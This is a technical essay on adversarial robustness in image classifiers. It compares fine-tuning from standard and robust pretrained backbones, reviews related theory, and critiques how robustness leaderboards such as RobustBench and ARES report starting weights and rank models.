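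A model that starts from standard pretraining can become robust without completely removing its fragile features, provided that it has a strong feature that can grow to outweigh them. If each weight moves in proportion to its gradient, the strong weight grows 47 times as fast as each weak one shrinks. The adversarial margin turns positive when the strong weight reaches about 2.08, while the weak weights are still at 0.98. Removing the weak weights entirely would take about 44 times as long.

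The example simplifies a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). In their model, a strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak features together predict it almost perfectly. They proved that when ε is at least twice the weak features' mean, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. This holds however the classifier was trained, so pretraining doesn't remove the tension between the objectives.

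### What the cosines measure

In the linear example, the cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients is +0.83 when all weights are positive. The two objectives push 100 of the 101 weights in opposite directions, but both strongly increase the most important weight. The measurement by Xu and colleagues replaces the full adversarial loss with the TRADES penalty, which depends only on changes in the prediction. Here, that penalty corresponds to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Reducing it lowers every weight, including the most important one, so the cosine with the clean gradient is −0.46.

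A classifier that ignores its input satisfies the TRADES penalty perfectly, so some conflict is built into the penalty. Xu and colleagues report cosines of about 0.5 to 0.9 for AutoLoRa, but these compare two losses that both involve the perturbed image, so the change in sign doesn't measure how much conflict AutoLoRa removed.

They also did not measure any network trained from scratch. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) treats conflict as a general property of adversarial training. It compares the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and finds that they conflict more as the attack budget grows. That would fit the longer delays at larger budgets, but nobody has shown that the conflict is worse when training starts from pretrained weights.

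A conflict between the clean and adversarial loss terms also can't directly explain the late start that Ngnawé and colleagues found, because they used classic adversarial training, which has no clean term. A conflict with the pretraining objective could still matter, but the problem would then lie in what the backbone has already learned.

### Distortion by a random head

A new head makes large errors at first. In full fine-tuning, the backbone changes to compensate for them, and this can damage features that were already good. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed this in a two-layer linear network, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B is the backbone and v the head. For training inputs X, labels Y and squared loss, the gradient for the backbone is

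$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Each row of this matrix is a combination of training inputs, so the features change only along directions that occur in the training data. The head adapts to the changed features and then fits the unchanged ones badly.

Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error that fine-tuning leaves on unfamiliar inputs. The bound holds throughout training and is higher when the initial head is further from the ideal one. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, good pretrained features, and training data that cover only part of the input space. If the features are perfect, fine-tuning from a random head always leaves some error on unfamiliar inputs, while fine-tuning from a linearly probed head leaves none.

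Their experiments with deep networks fit this account. Across ten tests on unfamiliar kinds of images, accuracy averaged 59.3% with full fine-tuning, 66.2% with linear probing, and 68.9% with linear probing followed by fine-tuning. On one dataset, training the head first also reduced how far the features moved by a factor of about twenty.

None of this work involved adversarial attacks. The theory covers models trained on clean images and tested on unfamiliar ones. Adversarial fine-tuning instead trains on perturbed images, which add new directions to the training data. If the explanation extends to attacks, a trained head should help most when the backbone is already robust and suits the task. Hua and colleagues' gains from linearly probed heads fit this pattern.

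Distortion from a random head can destroy some of a good backbone's useful features, but it explains the failures of standard backbones less well. Robust backbones learned the Aircraft dataset from equally random heads, and clean accuracy also fell early in training with FARE, which has no new head.

### Inherited non-robust features

The weak features in the linear example are what Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call useful but non-robust. For a label y of ±1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

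$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In the example, each weak feature scores 0.02 on the first measure and −0.01 on the second. Nothing in ordinary training favors one kind of feature over the other.

To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images slightly until a standard network assigned them to another class, then relabeled them with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified unmodified test images well, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes. In another experiment, they built images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier.

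Non-robust features don't explain all adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which instead exploit blind spots in one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful enough on their own for learning good representations.

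Fine-tuned networks inherit some of their fragility from pretraining. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18s without adversarial examples on seven datasets, starting either from scratch or from standard ImageNet weights. Under ten-step PGD attacks with a very small budget, apparently half of one pixel intensity level, the fine-tuned network was less accurate than the one trained from scratch on all seven datasets. On Pets, pretraining raised clean accuracy from 60.6% to 89.8% but lowered robust accuracy from 40.2% to 15.7%.

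Much of that gap disappears under a stronger attack. With AutoAttack at the same budget, the network trained from scratch on Pets fell to 5.6% and the fine-tuned one to 1.0%. On Flowers, the fine-tuned network did better, at 11.4% against 3.5%. The network trained from scratch stayed highly robust only on a synthetic dataset of letters, where it scored 99.7% and the fine-tuned one scored 0%.

A different test gives better evidence of inheritance. Zhang, Sang and colleagues made a single perturbation that caused the pretrained network to misclassify most images, then added it to images from the new tasks. This perturbation badly disrupted the fine-tuned networks but barely affected networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks must have kept some of the specific weaknesses of their backbone.

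In the matched experiments on ImageNet, Caltech256, Dogs and CUB, adversarial fine-tuning did better from standard pretrained weights than from random ones. This is evidence against inherited fragility being the main obstacle, because random weights have none to undo and should then have done better. Non-robust features could explain why standard backbones end up less robust than robust ones, but standard pretraining evidently also provides a benefit that outweighs them. In the linear example, that benefit might be the strong feature, which a model might not be able to learn from a small dataset.

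Adversarial training can also reverse the fragility, given enough time and data. *Feature Purification* (2020) describes a network trained adversarially, then on clean images, then adversarially again, for up to 50 epochs each. Training on clean images reduced robust accuracy to 0%, even when the early layers were frozen at their robust weights and only the later layers were trained. The final stage restored the robustness reached in the first.

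The linear example also suggests how fragile features could delay the start of learning. The strong feature might be missing if, for example, a backbone has no robust feature that separates two aircraft models. In that case, at ε = 0.03, the adversarial objective drives every weight to zero and the classifier ignores the image. At ε = 0.01, each weak feature still contributes +0.01, so the classifier can learn. Raising ε gradually would therefore provide a useful signal early in training. A linear model's weights would shrink again once ε passed 0.02, so a deep network would have to build stronger features before then. No experiment has yet shown that deep networks do this.

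### Too few updates or too few images

Fine-tuning usually combines small learning rates with few updates, so the weights may stay close to where they started. This would do little harm to a robust backbone but could keep a standard one from becoming robust. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who also fine-tuned a standard ResNet-18. The table gives robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The update counts assume each run lasted the full 60 epochs.

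| Dataset | Training images | Updates | Ordinary method: standard / robust backbone | AutoLoRa: standard / robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | about 22,000 | 13.3% / 30.1% | 27.2% / 32.7% |
| DTD | 2,760 | about 1,300 | 7.2% / 23.5% | 9.6% / 27.3% |

On CIFAR-100, AutoLoRa closed most of the gap between the two backbones. This may not support the gradient-conflict explanation, because TWINS reached 26.2% from the same standard backbone without separating the objectives. The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. AutoLoRa and TWINS started at 0.01, while the ordinary method's listed rate for CIFAR-100 is 0.001. That lower rate came from a search that suited robust backbones, which did best when their weights changed slowly. A standard backbone's weights may need to change much more.

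On DTD, the ordinary method also started at 0.01, and all three methods still did badly from standard weights. The robust backbone learned in the same 1,300 updates, so if that was too few for the standard weights, it was because they had to change more. DTD has about an eighteenth as many images as CIFAR-100 and was trained on for about an eighteenth as many updates, so these results can't separate the effects of too little training and too little data. Training on DTD for about 1,000 epochs would match the number of updates on CIFAR-100, leaving only the difference in images.

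Robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple case. Each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with the two centers on opposite sides of the origin. With a suitable amount of noise, a single labeled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy, about ε²√d examples suffice, and no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer:

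$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

Here n is the number of examples needed and c and c′ are constants. If d were the number of values in an image, √d would rise from 55 for a CIFAR-10 image to 388 for a 224×224 one. Neighboring pixels are strongly related, so this sevenfold increase is not a reliable estimate for real images. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which each coordinate takes one of two values. For such data, rounding the inputs reduces the number of examples needed to that of ordinary learning, so the number of extra examples robustness requires depends on how the data are distributed as well as on d.

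A network that lacks data should fit its attacked training images but fail on new ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a network fitted the training set under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. The networks that started learning late on Aircraft seem different, because they hardly distinguished between images at all. Raising the attack budget gradually also let them learn from the same images, so a shortage of images alone can't explain their failure.

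Data may still limit how robust a network becomes once it starts learning. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to a learner that knows nothing about the classes beyond its n examples, but pretraining can provide other knowledge. Robust pretraining could supply features that a network can't learn from a few thousand aircraft photographs. This is consistent with standard backbones coming close to robust ones on CIFAR-10 but falling well behind on small, fine-grained datasets.

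### A bound for frozen backbones

For linear probing, theory gives a direct link between the backbone's robustness and the classifier's. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, considered a classifier f(x) = Wg(x), with backbone g and linear head W. They measured how far an attack can move the features of an image, averaged this over n images, and called the result the adversarial sensitivity score. With probability at least 1 − p,

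$$L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; \|W\|_{*}\, C_1 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/p)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the increase in expected loss under attack. C₁ limits how quickly the loss can change with the classifier's output, and C₂ is an upper limit on the loss. For cross-entropy, C₁ is 2 and ‖W‖* is the length of the longest row of W. The n images must be independent samples from the new task, and the classifier must be fixed before they are drawn, so they can't be images it was trained on.

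The bound guarantees a small increase in loss when the features barely move, but a large movement doesn't always cause failure, because it may be in directions that don't affect the head's output. The bound is also loose. In six tests with robust backbones, the sensitivity score was 12 to 55 times as large as the rescaled increase in loss that it limits. A related theorem guarantees that a prediction can't change if the features move less than a certain margin. For one backbone on CIFAR-10, this guarantee covered 13.4% of images, while 42.2% withstood the actual attack.

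The formula still applies to a fully fine-tuned network, but only if the score is computed from the fine-tuned backbone. The score from before fine-tuning no longer predicts the outcome. Nern and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning, apparently without adversarial training in either case. Each table cell gives the score after training, followed by robust accuracy.

| Robust backbone | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
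|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 / 42.2% | 8.93 / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 / 56.2% | 6.68 / 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 / 56.8% | 6.86 / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 / 15.8% | 12.6 / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 / 0% | 9.0 / 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 / 85.3% | 3.8 / 85.8% |

Linear probing leaves the backbone unchanged, so the backbone's score after probing is the same as its score before fine-tuning. Linear probes tended to be robust when this score was low, but full fine-tuning destroyed much of that robustness for the CIFAR-100 backbone. The ImageNet backbone had a very high score on Fashion-MNIST images, and full fine-tuning lowered it and raised robust accuracy from zero to 63.5%. A high score can therefore mean that the backbone should change, rather than that the task can't be learned robustly.

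The same experiments give mixed support for the idea that randomly initialized heads distort good features. Training the head before full fine-tuning improved robust accuracy in four of the six cases, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the CIFAR-100 backbone's accuracy from 3.9% to 1.4%.

### Theory from random weights

Recent theory of adversarial training still mostly assumes that models start from random weights. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (April 2026) gave what they describe as the first theoretical analysis for vision transformers. Their network has one attention layer and a fixed linear output, and its attention and value matrices start with small Gaussian random values. In each image, one patch carries the class signal and the others contain noise.

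One study of adversarial training in transformers found three regimes, which depend on the size of the perturbations. With small perturbations, adversarial training closely follows ordinary training. With moderate ones, attention hardly moves from its nearly uniform starting point, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. In both of these regimes, the network can fit its training data under attack and still generalize well, given enough signal. Large perturbations cause substantial errors on new images.

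The proof's result for moderate attacks depends on the random initialization. A pretrained transformer already has selective attention, and the proof doesn't show whether moderate attacks would preserve it, erase it or leave the model stuck in a poor state. The earlier theory that Zhang, Ding and colleagues review covers linear models, two-layer networks and linear transformers that adapt through examples in their input, but not adversarial fine-tuning of a pretrained backbone.

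### Standard against adversarial pretraining

A theorem from October 2026 separates the two kinds of pretraining. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied linear transformers, whose attention has no softmax. These transformers learn in context: they read labeled examples of a new task as part of their input, then classify another item without changing any weights. The attacker perturbs only that item, not the examples.

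Each task has two Gaussian classes, and the tasks differ by a random rotation. Suppose pretraining covers T tasks with N examples each, the network is deep enough, and the attack is too weak to cancel the difference between the classes. Kumano proved that after adversarial pretraining, the robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

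With high probability, the gap vanishes as the numbers of tasks and examples grow. After standard pretraining, however, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited tasks and examples, except in special cases where the best clean and robust classifiers are the same.

The gap arises because clean and robust pretraining give features different weights. If the features vary independently, the best clean classifier gives each one a weight of mean divided by variance, μ/λ. The best robust classifier uses μ/(λ + τ), where τ grows with the strength of the attack. For example, if one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, their clean weights are 1 and 10. With τ = 1, their robust weights are 0.5 and about 0.1. Both features contribute equally to the clean classifier's average margin, but that classifier is ten times as sensitive to a change in the weaker feature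 as to the same change in the stronger one. The robust classifier relies almost entirely on the stronger feature, whose mean is harder for an attacker to cancel.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes not used in pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. Even after adversarial pretraining, robust prediction needs more data than clean prediction. In the theoretical setting, getting within a fixed distance of the lowest achievable error takes one example for clean prediction but a number proportional to √d for robust prediction.

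These theorems don't settle what happens in fine-tuning, because they cover networks whose weights stay fixed after pretraining, with no new head and no training on attacks against the new task. They also assume that all tasks share the same underlying means and variances, which aircraft and everyday photographs do not. The closest parallel is a frozen backbone with a linear probe, where standard pretraining fails and robust pretraining works. Adversarial fine-tuning could replace a standard backbone's fragile features, but the theorems don't address whether a few thousand images are enough to do so.

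## What this means for robustness benchmarks

Practitioners often choose an architecture or training method from a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found on ImageNet that starting weights can change which of two architectures is more robust, so a ranking is hard to use without knowing which weights each network started from. RobustBench and ARES, two public collections of robust classifiers, leave much of this information unclear.

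### How RobustBench and ARES rank models

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks networks by robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench tests every network with the full AutoAttack. Outsiders can also submit attacks tailored to a particular network, and RobustBench then uses the lowest reliably measured accuracy.

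To qualify, a network must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and classify without running an optimization loop. Defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The rules standardize testing but not training, so a network may be trained from any starting weights, with any data or schedule.

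The table published with the RobustBench software lists each network's paper, clean accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture and venue. It has no column for starting weights, although readers can guess some from a paper's title. These are five of its CIFAR-10 entries, the newest of which date from 2024.

| Rank | Network | Clean | Robust | Clue to the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | None |
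| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 73.1% | "Post-training" in the title |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.1% | 71.6% | None |
| 6 | ResNet-152 combined with WideResNet-70-16 | 95.2% | 69.7% | "Training-free" in the title |
| 58 | WideResNet-28-10 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 87.1% | 54.9% | "Pre-training" in the title |

The second and sixth entries modify or combine finished networks. The first and third probably started from random weights, as wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 usually do, but a reader would have to check the paper. The website also marks entries that used extra data, which identifies some pretrained networks, but not those that started from a standard ImageNet classifier and then trained adversarially on the same images. Starting that way raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

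ARES, from Tsinghua University, provides robust ImageNet networks with their accuracy on clean images and under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four of these networks. The four networks' scores at 4/255 come from the same 1,000 images.

| Network | Weights | Clean | AutoAttack | Adversarial training |
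|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% | Shorter, with SGD |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% | 300 epochs, AdamW, stronger augmentation |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% | Same as ViT-B/16 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | Same as ViT-B/16 |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were also among RobustBench's 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries in February 2025. Reznik and colleagues describe the optimizer, schedule and augmentation but not the starting weights. Ngnawé and colleagues used smaller ARES networks and listed the pretraining data as ImageNet-22k followed by ImageNet-1k for the robust Swin-B, but only ImageNet-1k for the robust ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and ResNet-50. Even "ImageNet-1k" could mean that adversarial training started from random weights or from a standard classifier trained on the same images.

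If the large networks follow the same pattern, Swin-L's 2.2-point lead over ConvNeXt-L could partly come from its extra pretraining data. The lead could also be due to chance, because a score of about 60% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

### Gaps that architecture may not explain

Two entries in the CIFAR-10 table show how the effect of starting weights can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. The WideResNet-28-10 by Hendrycks and colleagues has 54.9% robust accuracy, and the WideResNet-34-20 by Rice and colleagues has 53.4%. The numbers in each name are the network's depth and width multiplier, so the less robust network is deeper and wider, with about five times as many weights. Someone comparing only architectures and scores might conclude that smaller networks are more robust.

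Other entries in the same table suggest instead that larger networks are more robust. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.7% and a WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.3%. The networks ranked first and third, a WideResNet-94-16 and a WideResNet-82-8, come from one paper, and the larger is 2.1 points ahead. The smaller network by Hendrycks and colleagues probably scores higher than the one by Rice and colleagues because it started from adversarial pretraining on ImageNet rather than random weights. Their training recipes also differed, so we can't tell from the table how much each difference contributed.

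The ARES networks show the same problem with recipes. ViT-B/16 is 7.5 points more robust than ResNet-101, but it also had a longer schedule, a different optimizer, stronger augmentation and nearly twice as many weights. The recipe, rather than the transformer architecture, could plausibly explain the whole gap, because Debenedetti and colleagues gained 9.4 points on ImageNet by changing only the augmentation. Testing this would require training ResNet-101 for as long and tuning it as well.

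Leaderboard entries can also share weights. Reznik and colleagues wanted additional networks that were independent of the four above, so they excluded seven of RobustBench's top 24. Three of the seven were built on the ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L weights. Tallying top entries by architecture can therefore count one successful training run several times.

### A blurred label: "vanilla" adversarial training

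Research papers can also obscure whether a model was pretrained. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights, and compares it with "vanilla adversarial training", labelled AT in its tables. Its residual networks started from random weights, but its transformers started from ImageNet-1k weights. The paper mentions this in the text but not in the table of transformer results. These are the AT results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

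| Network | Starting weights | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Random | 200 | 82.4% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 40 | 85.5% | 48.3% |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet-1k | 40 | 84.1% | 47.3% |

ViT-B appears slightly more robust than ResNet-18 under the same method if the second column is left out. Mo and colleagues also reached 48.3% with a ViT-B that started from standard ImageNet weights, and they found that pretraining added about 16 points on average. ViT-B would probably have been much less robust than ResNet-18 if it had started from random weights.

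Jin and colleagues' main comparison, between training with and without the penalty, is still fair for these transformers because both versions started from the same weights. The penalty raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on Imagenette. But Imagenette's ten classes come from ImageNet, so the larger gain may depend on the backbone having been pretrained on those classes.

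In another comparison, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a robust WideResNet-28-10 from earlier work for five more epochs with the penalty and generated images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.0% to 61.4%, but the extra training could explain the gain, because they don't report results for a network trained for the same five epochs without the penalty.

A clear label would give the starting weights and the method together, such as "classic adversarial training from standard ImageNet-1k weights".

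### Expected robustness

RobustBench ranks networks at a single budget, which hides how they perform under smaller perturbations. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore proposed expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to a target ε_g:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon$$

This is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, divided by the curve's width. Ngnawé and colleagues estimate it by measuring accuracy at steps of 1/255 and joining the points with straight lines, which is the trapezoidal rule. With a target of 4/255, and A_i for the accuracy at i/255, the estimate is

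$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{A_0}{2}+A_1+A_2+A_3+\frac{A_4}{2}\right)$$

The Caltech256 experiment compared two Swin networks, one trained with a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255 and the other with a budget that rose gradually to 4/255.

| Training budget | Clean | At 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 79.97% | 57.16% | 69.19% |
| Scheduled | 85.43% | 56.39% | 72.04% |

At the target budget, the fixed-budget network is 0.77 points more accurate, but the scheduled one has 2.85 points more expected robustness. Rearranging the trapezoidal formula gives their average accuracy at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, which is 69.4% for the fixed budget and 72.4% for the schedule. Most of the scheduled network's lead in expected robustness therefore comes from accuracy under small attacks, and clean accuracy directly contributes only about 0.7 points.

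Expected robustness is an average, so it can hide the worst case. An attacker who may use any budget up to 4/255 will normally use all of it, because a larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker. For a standard ConvNeXt on Stanford Dogs, the schedule raised expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2% but lowered accuracy at 4/255 from 31.6% to 26.3%. Choosing by expected robustness would therefore favor the network that is 5.3 points less accurate against a full-strength attack.

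The schedule doesn't always improve expected robustness, though. With a robust ConvNeXt on Aircraft at 8/255, it lowered accuracy at the target from 48.0% to 36.5% and expected robustness from 62.2% to 57.1%.

Ngnawé and colleagues note that a benchmark can replace the uniform average with one weighted to match the expected threat. Putting all the weight on the target budget gives ordinary robust accuracy, and putting it all on zero gives clean accuracy. Since few benchmark designers know how often attackers will use each budget, a leaderboard should rank models by robust accuracy at the target budget and list clean accuracy and expected robustness beside it. It could also include the full curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which compares 16 defenses against 15 attacks, plots this curve as well as accuracy against attack strength.

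The extra measurements need not take long. On four H100 GPUs, Ngnawé and colleagues could test a network with APGD at budgets from 0 to 16/255 in five minutes or less, while AutoAttack took at least four hours and sometimes more than a day. In eight comparisons with Swin, the two attacks' estimates of expected robustness differed by at most 1.3 points. A benchmark could use APGD for the curve and AutoAttack only at the target budget.

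### Attacks that start from the public backbone

Attackers can often download the backbone of a fine-tuned network, which exposes it to a threat that a network trained from scratch largely avoids. Ban and Dong showed in 2022 that attackers can craft perturbations on a pretrained encoder without knowing the task it will later perform. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that such attacks can still work after the owner has fine-tuned the model on private data.

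This test can't replace AutoAttack, because at the same perturbation budget, an ideal attacker with full access to the tuned network can do at least as much damage as one who sees only the backbone. But attackers often don't have full access, and two networks with the same accuracy under AutoAttack could differ in how vulnerable they are to attacks built from their backbones alone. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that a perturbation made on a pretrained network badly disrupted networks fine-tuned from it, but barely affected networks trained from scratch.

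A benchmark for fine-tuning should therefore also report accuracy under perturbations computed using only the released backbone. It should test the same perturbations on a network of the same architecture trained from scratch on the same task. If that network resists them much better, the fine-tuned model's vulnerability probably came from the pretrained weights.

Benchmarks need a separate column for results against attacks built from public encoders. Lei and colleagues combine two adversarially fine-tuned public encoders with a third encoder trained privately on clean images, and use each encoder's confidence to decide between them. They assume that the attacker works from public encoders, so good results don't show how well the defense would withstand someone who could see all three encoders and attack the combined system.

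Benchmarks should also report clean accuracy alongside these results. Lei and colleagues report that Gen-AF, an earlier defense against such attacks, raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%.

### What to report and what to vary

Every leaderboard entry should identify its exact starting weights and the data and objective used to pretrain them. For robust backbones, it should also give the attack and budget used in pretraining. Without this information, the reversals that Singh and colleagues found between ConvNeXt and ViT would be impossible to interpret. If an entry modifies another entry's weights, the leaderboard should link the two.

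Benchmarks of fine-tuning also need to include networks trained from random weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* doesn't include any. These networks need at least one task with enough data to learn from. In experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on about 6,000 images from CUB reached only 3.7% robust accuracy. If several networks scored that low, the differences between them would mostly be noise.

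Each configuration needs its own tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* criticizes earlier benchmarks for using one set of hyperparameters throughout, and the conflicting results for ConvNeXt with a fixed budget show why tuning matters. Tuning should include the budget schedule, because the schedule reversed the ranking of Swin and ConvNeXt at 8/255. Promising runs should continue past the early plateau, and the choice between them should be based on robust validation accuracy.

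Benchmarks should vary dataset size separately from the task. Standard backbones nearly matched robust ones in several CIFAR-10 experiments but fell well behind on Aircraft, which has fewer images and classes that are more alike. Training on a small random subset of CIFAR-10 would help show how much of this difference comes from dataset size. Benchmarks should also vary the fine-tuning protocol, because robust backbones ranked highest when fine-tuning lasted five epochs or the backbone was frozen, but not after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

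Finally, a benchmark should report how well its rankings agree across settings. Kendall's τ is a simple measure:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they agree on the order of half the pairs and disagree on the other half, and −1 when they are exactly opposite. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, 12 of 15 pairs of networks kept their order when the starting weights changed from random to standard, so τ is 0.6. For the five architecture families that could be compared across benchmarks, τ between training from scratch and fine-tuning was 0.8 with TRADES and 0 with classic adversarial training.

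Kendall's τ is unreliable for small sets of networks. With six networks in random order, τ would be at least 0.6 about 7% of the time. Repeated runs would show which reversals in ranking are larger than the normal variation between runs, and the benchmark could count closely matched pairs as ties.

### Linear probing as a cheap proxy

Benchmark designers could save compute by screening backbones before choosing which to fine-tune fully. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* recommends adversarial linear probing for this, especially with TRADES. In its experiments, linear probing predicted the results of 50-epoch full fine-tuning better than five epochs of full fine-tuning did.

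The benchmark's rankings support this under only one of its two scores. The table shows how many of the ten best configurations under each lower-compute protocol were also among the ten best after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Ten configurations chosen at random from the 80 would include about one of those ten.

| Cheap protocol | By sum score | By Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 7 | 1 |
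| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 4 | 2 |

Seven of linear probing's top ten configurations by sum score used standard backbones, and all seven were also in the final top ten. The other three used robust backbones and finished 20th, 29th and 39th. The one that finished 39th, a robust DeiT-Small with classic adversarial training, was linear probing's overall winner and finished 37th by Borda score. Linear probing can therefore help choose among standard backbones, but it ranks robust ones far too high when the goal is full fine-tuning.

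Linear probing probably works for standard backbones because their scores mostly reflect how good their features are on clean and corrupted images. A high linear probing score is therefore weak evidence that a backbone will resist attacks best after full fine-tuning.

Adversarial linear probing also saves little compute, because the attack still runs through the whole backbone. If a forward pass, a backward pass to the input and a weight-gradient calculation each use about the same compute, linear probing with a ten-step attack needs about 91% as much compute as full fine-tuning for the same number of epochs.

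Ordinary linear probing would take far less compute, because the backbone's features can be computed once and reused. It might identify good standard backbones almost as well, but *A Guide to Robust Generalization* didn't test it. Benchmark designers could use it to make a shortlist, then check its predictions on a random sample of the rejected backbones to see whether the shortlist left out any good ones.

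### A possible design and its cost

A useful benchmark could be much smaller than the existing one. Six architectures have both standard and robust public backbones: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ConvNeXt-Base, DeiT-Small, ViT-Base and Swin-Base. The benchmark could train each one from random, standard and robust weights, using both classic adversarial training and TRADES. This gives 36 configurations per task, with 12 combinations of architecture and loss to rank for each type of starting weights.

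Three tasks would separate the main explanations: Aircraft with its 3,334 training images, CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images, and a random subset of 3,334 CIFAR-10 training images. Comparing the two CIFAR-10 tasks would show the effect of dataset size, and comparing Aircraft with the CIFAR-10 subset would show the effect of the classes and images when dataset size is the same. Running each configuration three times on each small task and once on the large one would take 252 runs.

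The proposed benchmark would take roughly a year and a half on one V100, an older graphics card. The 1,440 runs behind the final results in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* took about one GPU-year, with perhaps nine hours for each 50-epoch run of full fine-tuning. The estimate assumes that GPU time grows with dataset size and that training from random initialization needs four times as many epochs. Under these assumptions, runs from random initialization account for two thirds of the total. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also used about six GPU-years on prototypes and early experiments, so the proposed benchmark would need additional GPU time for preliminary work.
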